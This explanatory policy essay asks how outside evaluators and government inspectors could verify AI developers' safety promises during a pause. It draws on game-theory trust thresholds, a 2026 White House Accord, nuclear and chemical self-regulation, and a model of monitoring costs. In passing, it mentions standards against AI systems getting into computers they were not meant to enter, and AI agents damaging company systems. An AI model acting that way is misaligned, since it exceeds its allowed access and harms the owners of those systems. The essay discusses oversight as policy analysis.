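How much an inspection raises a developer's trust in a rival depends on how much the developer trusts the inspector. Suppose a developer sees a 50 percent chance that its rival is keeping a promise, and will cooperate only if that chance is at least 67 percent. The inspector, who would catch 80 percent of violations if honest, reports none. If the developer is sure the inspector is honest, its trust in the rival rises to about 83 percent and it cooperates. If it sees a 60 percent chance that the inspector would cover for the rival, its trust rises only to about 60 percent and it races. To cooperate, it must be at least 63 percent sure that the inspector is honest.

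An honest inspector that caught only half of all violations would bring the developer's trust just to the threshold, and any doubt about the inspector would put it below. Understaffing can therefore damage trust as much as bias can. This calculation leaves out deterrence, which makes inspection more useful because a rival that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat.

Developers could make inspectors more acceptable by helping to choose one another's. In commercial arbitration, each party often names one arbitrator, and those two pick a third. A company that had helped choose its rival's evaluators would find it harder to dismiss their findings. Stricter rules on conflicts of interest, like those for accountants, would also help. Gyges suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its ties publicly. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses repeatable tests, according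 to EconoTimes. An evaluator's friendships matter less if a second evaluator can repeat the test.

Hiring bigger firms would solve the staffing problem but create other conflicts of interest. Accenture has far more people than METR, but it also partners with Anthropic to help Accenture's clients use Claude.

### The White House Accord

President Trump, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, the accord covers xAI. No Chinese developer signed.

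The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Its standards also include protections against AI systems getting into computers they weren't meant to enter (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Amodei called the pact only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

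On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and until the standards exist, the auditors can check little more than whether each company follows its own policies.

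The accord is voluntary, so a company that doesn't comply breaks no law. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing". A company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment and the anger of an administration that buys its products and decides which rules it faces. The accord also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so the companies know Washington could do more. These pressures may be enough to make companies hire auditors, which outsiders can easily confirm. They are much less likely to make a company follow an auditor's recommendation to delay a profitable model.

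Even a modest penalty could greatly reduce how much the companies need to trust each other. In the starting case of the two-company game (*a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 8, *d* = 4), a fine of 2 for defecting, whatever the rival does, lowers *c* to 6 and *d* to 2. The trust threshold then falls from 67 to 33 percent.

### What happened in the nuclear and chemical industries

Two American industries have tried to police themselves after a disaster, one with a strong regulator behind it and the other largely without penalties.

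Nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO's inspectors, who include staff on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The public doesn't see the grades, but the heads of the other utilities learn them, and the industry's own insurer has used them in setting premiums. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the utilities believed that another serious accident at any plant could close them all.

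INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant. In 1987 the commission closed Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. According to Rees, INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO pressed the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

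American reactors ran at under 60 percent of capacity on average around 1980 and have run at about 90 percent since the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. None has had an accident as bad as Three Mile Island since. INPO can't take all the credit, because the commission tightened its rules over the same period and owners earn more from a reactor that runs reliably. INPO and the commission also both failed to catch corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor lid down to a thin inner lining.

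The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required its members to follow codes on pollution and safety. For more than a decade, members reported on their own progress without compulsory outside audits, and in practice the association didn't punish those that fell short.

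In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, cut their toxic emissions more slowly than comparable companies outside it. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, in a 2013 study of plants from 1988 to 2001, estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent relative to similar plants. In another 2013 paper, however, they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69 percent.

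Those results may differ because accidents damage a company's own plant and hurt its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, the members did what was in their own interest and neglected the rest. AI companies under a voluntary scheme might likewise work hard to stop their agents from damaging the companies' own systems, and do less about dangers that mostly affect other people.

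The White House Accord falls between Responsible Care and INPO. It asks for outside auditors from the start, which Responsible Care did not, but it isn't backed by a regulator that can shut anything down. Like nuclear utilities, AI companies have a reason to care about one another's safety, since a disaster at one would probably bring restrictions on all of them. But INPO's experience at Peach Bottom suggests that peer pressure works best after a regulator has shown it will act.

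### Why verification gets harder during a pause

Inspectors who are good enough when a pause begins may not be good enough later. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to stop advancing frontier AI. Either could secretly start again.

The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader, which close about a tenth of the gap each month. At the start, 81 percent of its progress comes from the leader. That share shrinks as the gap narrows, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, which is how long the leader has to discover the cheating and respond. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when the leader has less time. An agreement can last if the necessary monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating, which in Gan's example requires a response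 time of at least 6.89 months.

Both countries keep adding chips while they pause. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that started cheating after two years would have four times its initial research capacity and would catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12. The response time falls below the critical value in month 18.9, after which the agreement is no longer worth policing.

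| Case | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |

The closer the two countries are in computing power, the less time they have to respond. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to this case than to the main example, so companies probably need close monitoring from the first day of a joint pause. At Gan's rate, computing power would grow about 17 percent during a six-week delay, which hardly matters. The growth matters a great deal over a slowdown of a year or two, and inspectors would have to get faster as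 the slowdown went on. Limits on buying new chips would have a similar effect to better inspection, since the response time shrinks only because computing power grows.

These numbers are illustrative, because Gan assumes the countries' payoffs and takes the speed and danger of AI development from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The cost of monitoring covers only the resources it uses and leaves out the risk that inspectors let secrets slip, which worried Anthropic enough to redact METR's evidence. With that risk included, an agreement would probably fail sooner.

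### What verification can't replace

A good inspector could let a developer stop relying on its rival's word about what the rival has done and is doing now, but the developer would then have to rely on the inspector's honesty and security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. An evaluator that works inside several rivals gathers secrets from all of them, which makes it a more attractive target than any one company's safety team.

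A government inspector with legal powers would address the complaint that Anthropic can end METR's access. But developers would then have to trust the government to treat them equally. The Straits Times reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Each company will want to know who sits on it, especially Anthropic, given its dispute with the Pentagon. A developer that expects the government to favour a competitor may prefer an inspector with weaker powers.

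Some things would be hidden from any inspector. Companies outside the arrangement could race while its members held back. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed covers only tasks with a clear right answer, so open-ended research could be moving faster or slower without anyone measuring it. Inspectors who check dates and computing power may also miss a better training method that a few researchers have developed but not yet used.

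An inspector also can't report on decisions that a company hasn't made yet. Until February 2026, an embedded evaluator could have certified every month that Anthropic was keeping its promise to pause. Anthropic then publicly withdrew the promise, which broke no rule that an evaluator could have reported.
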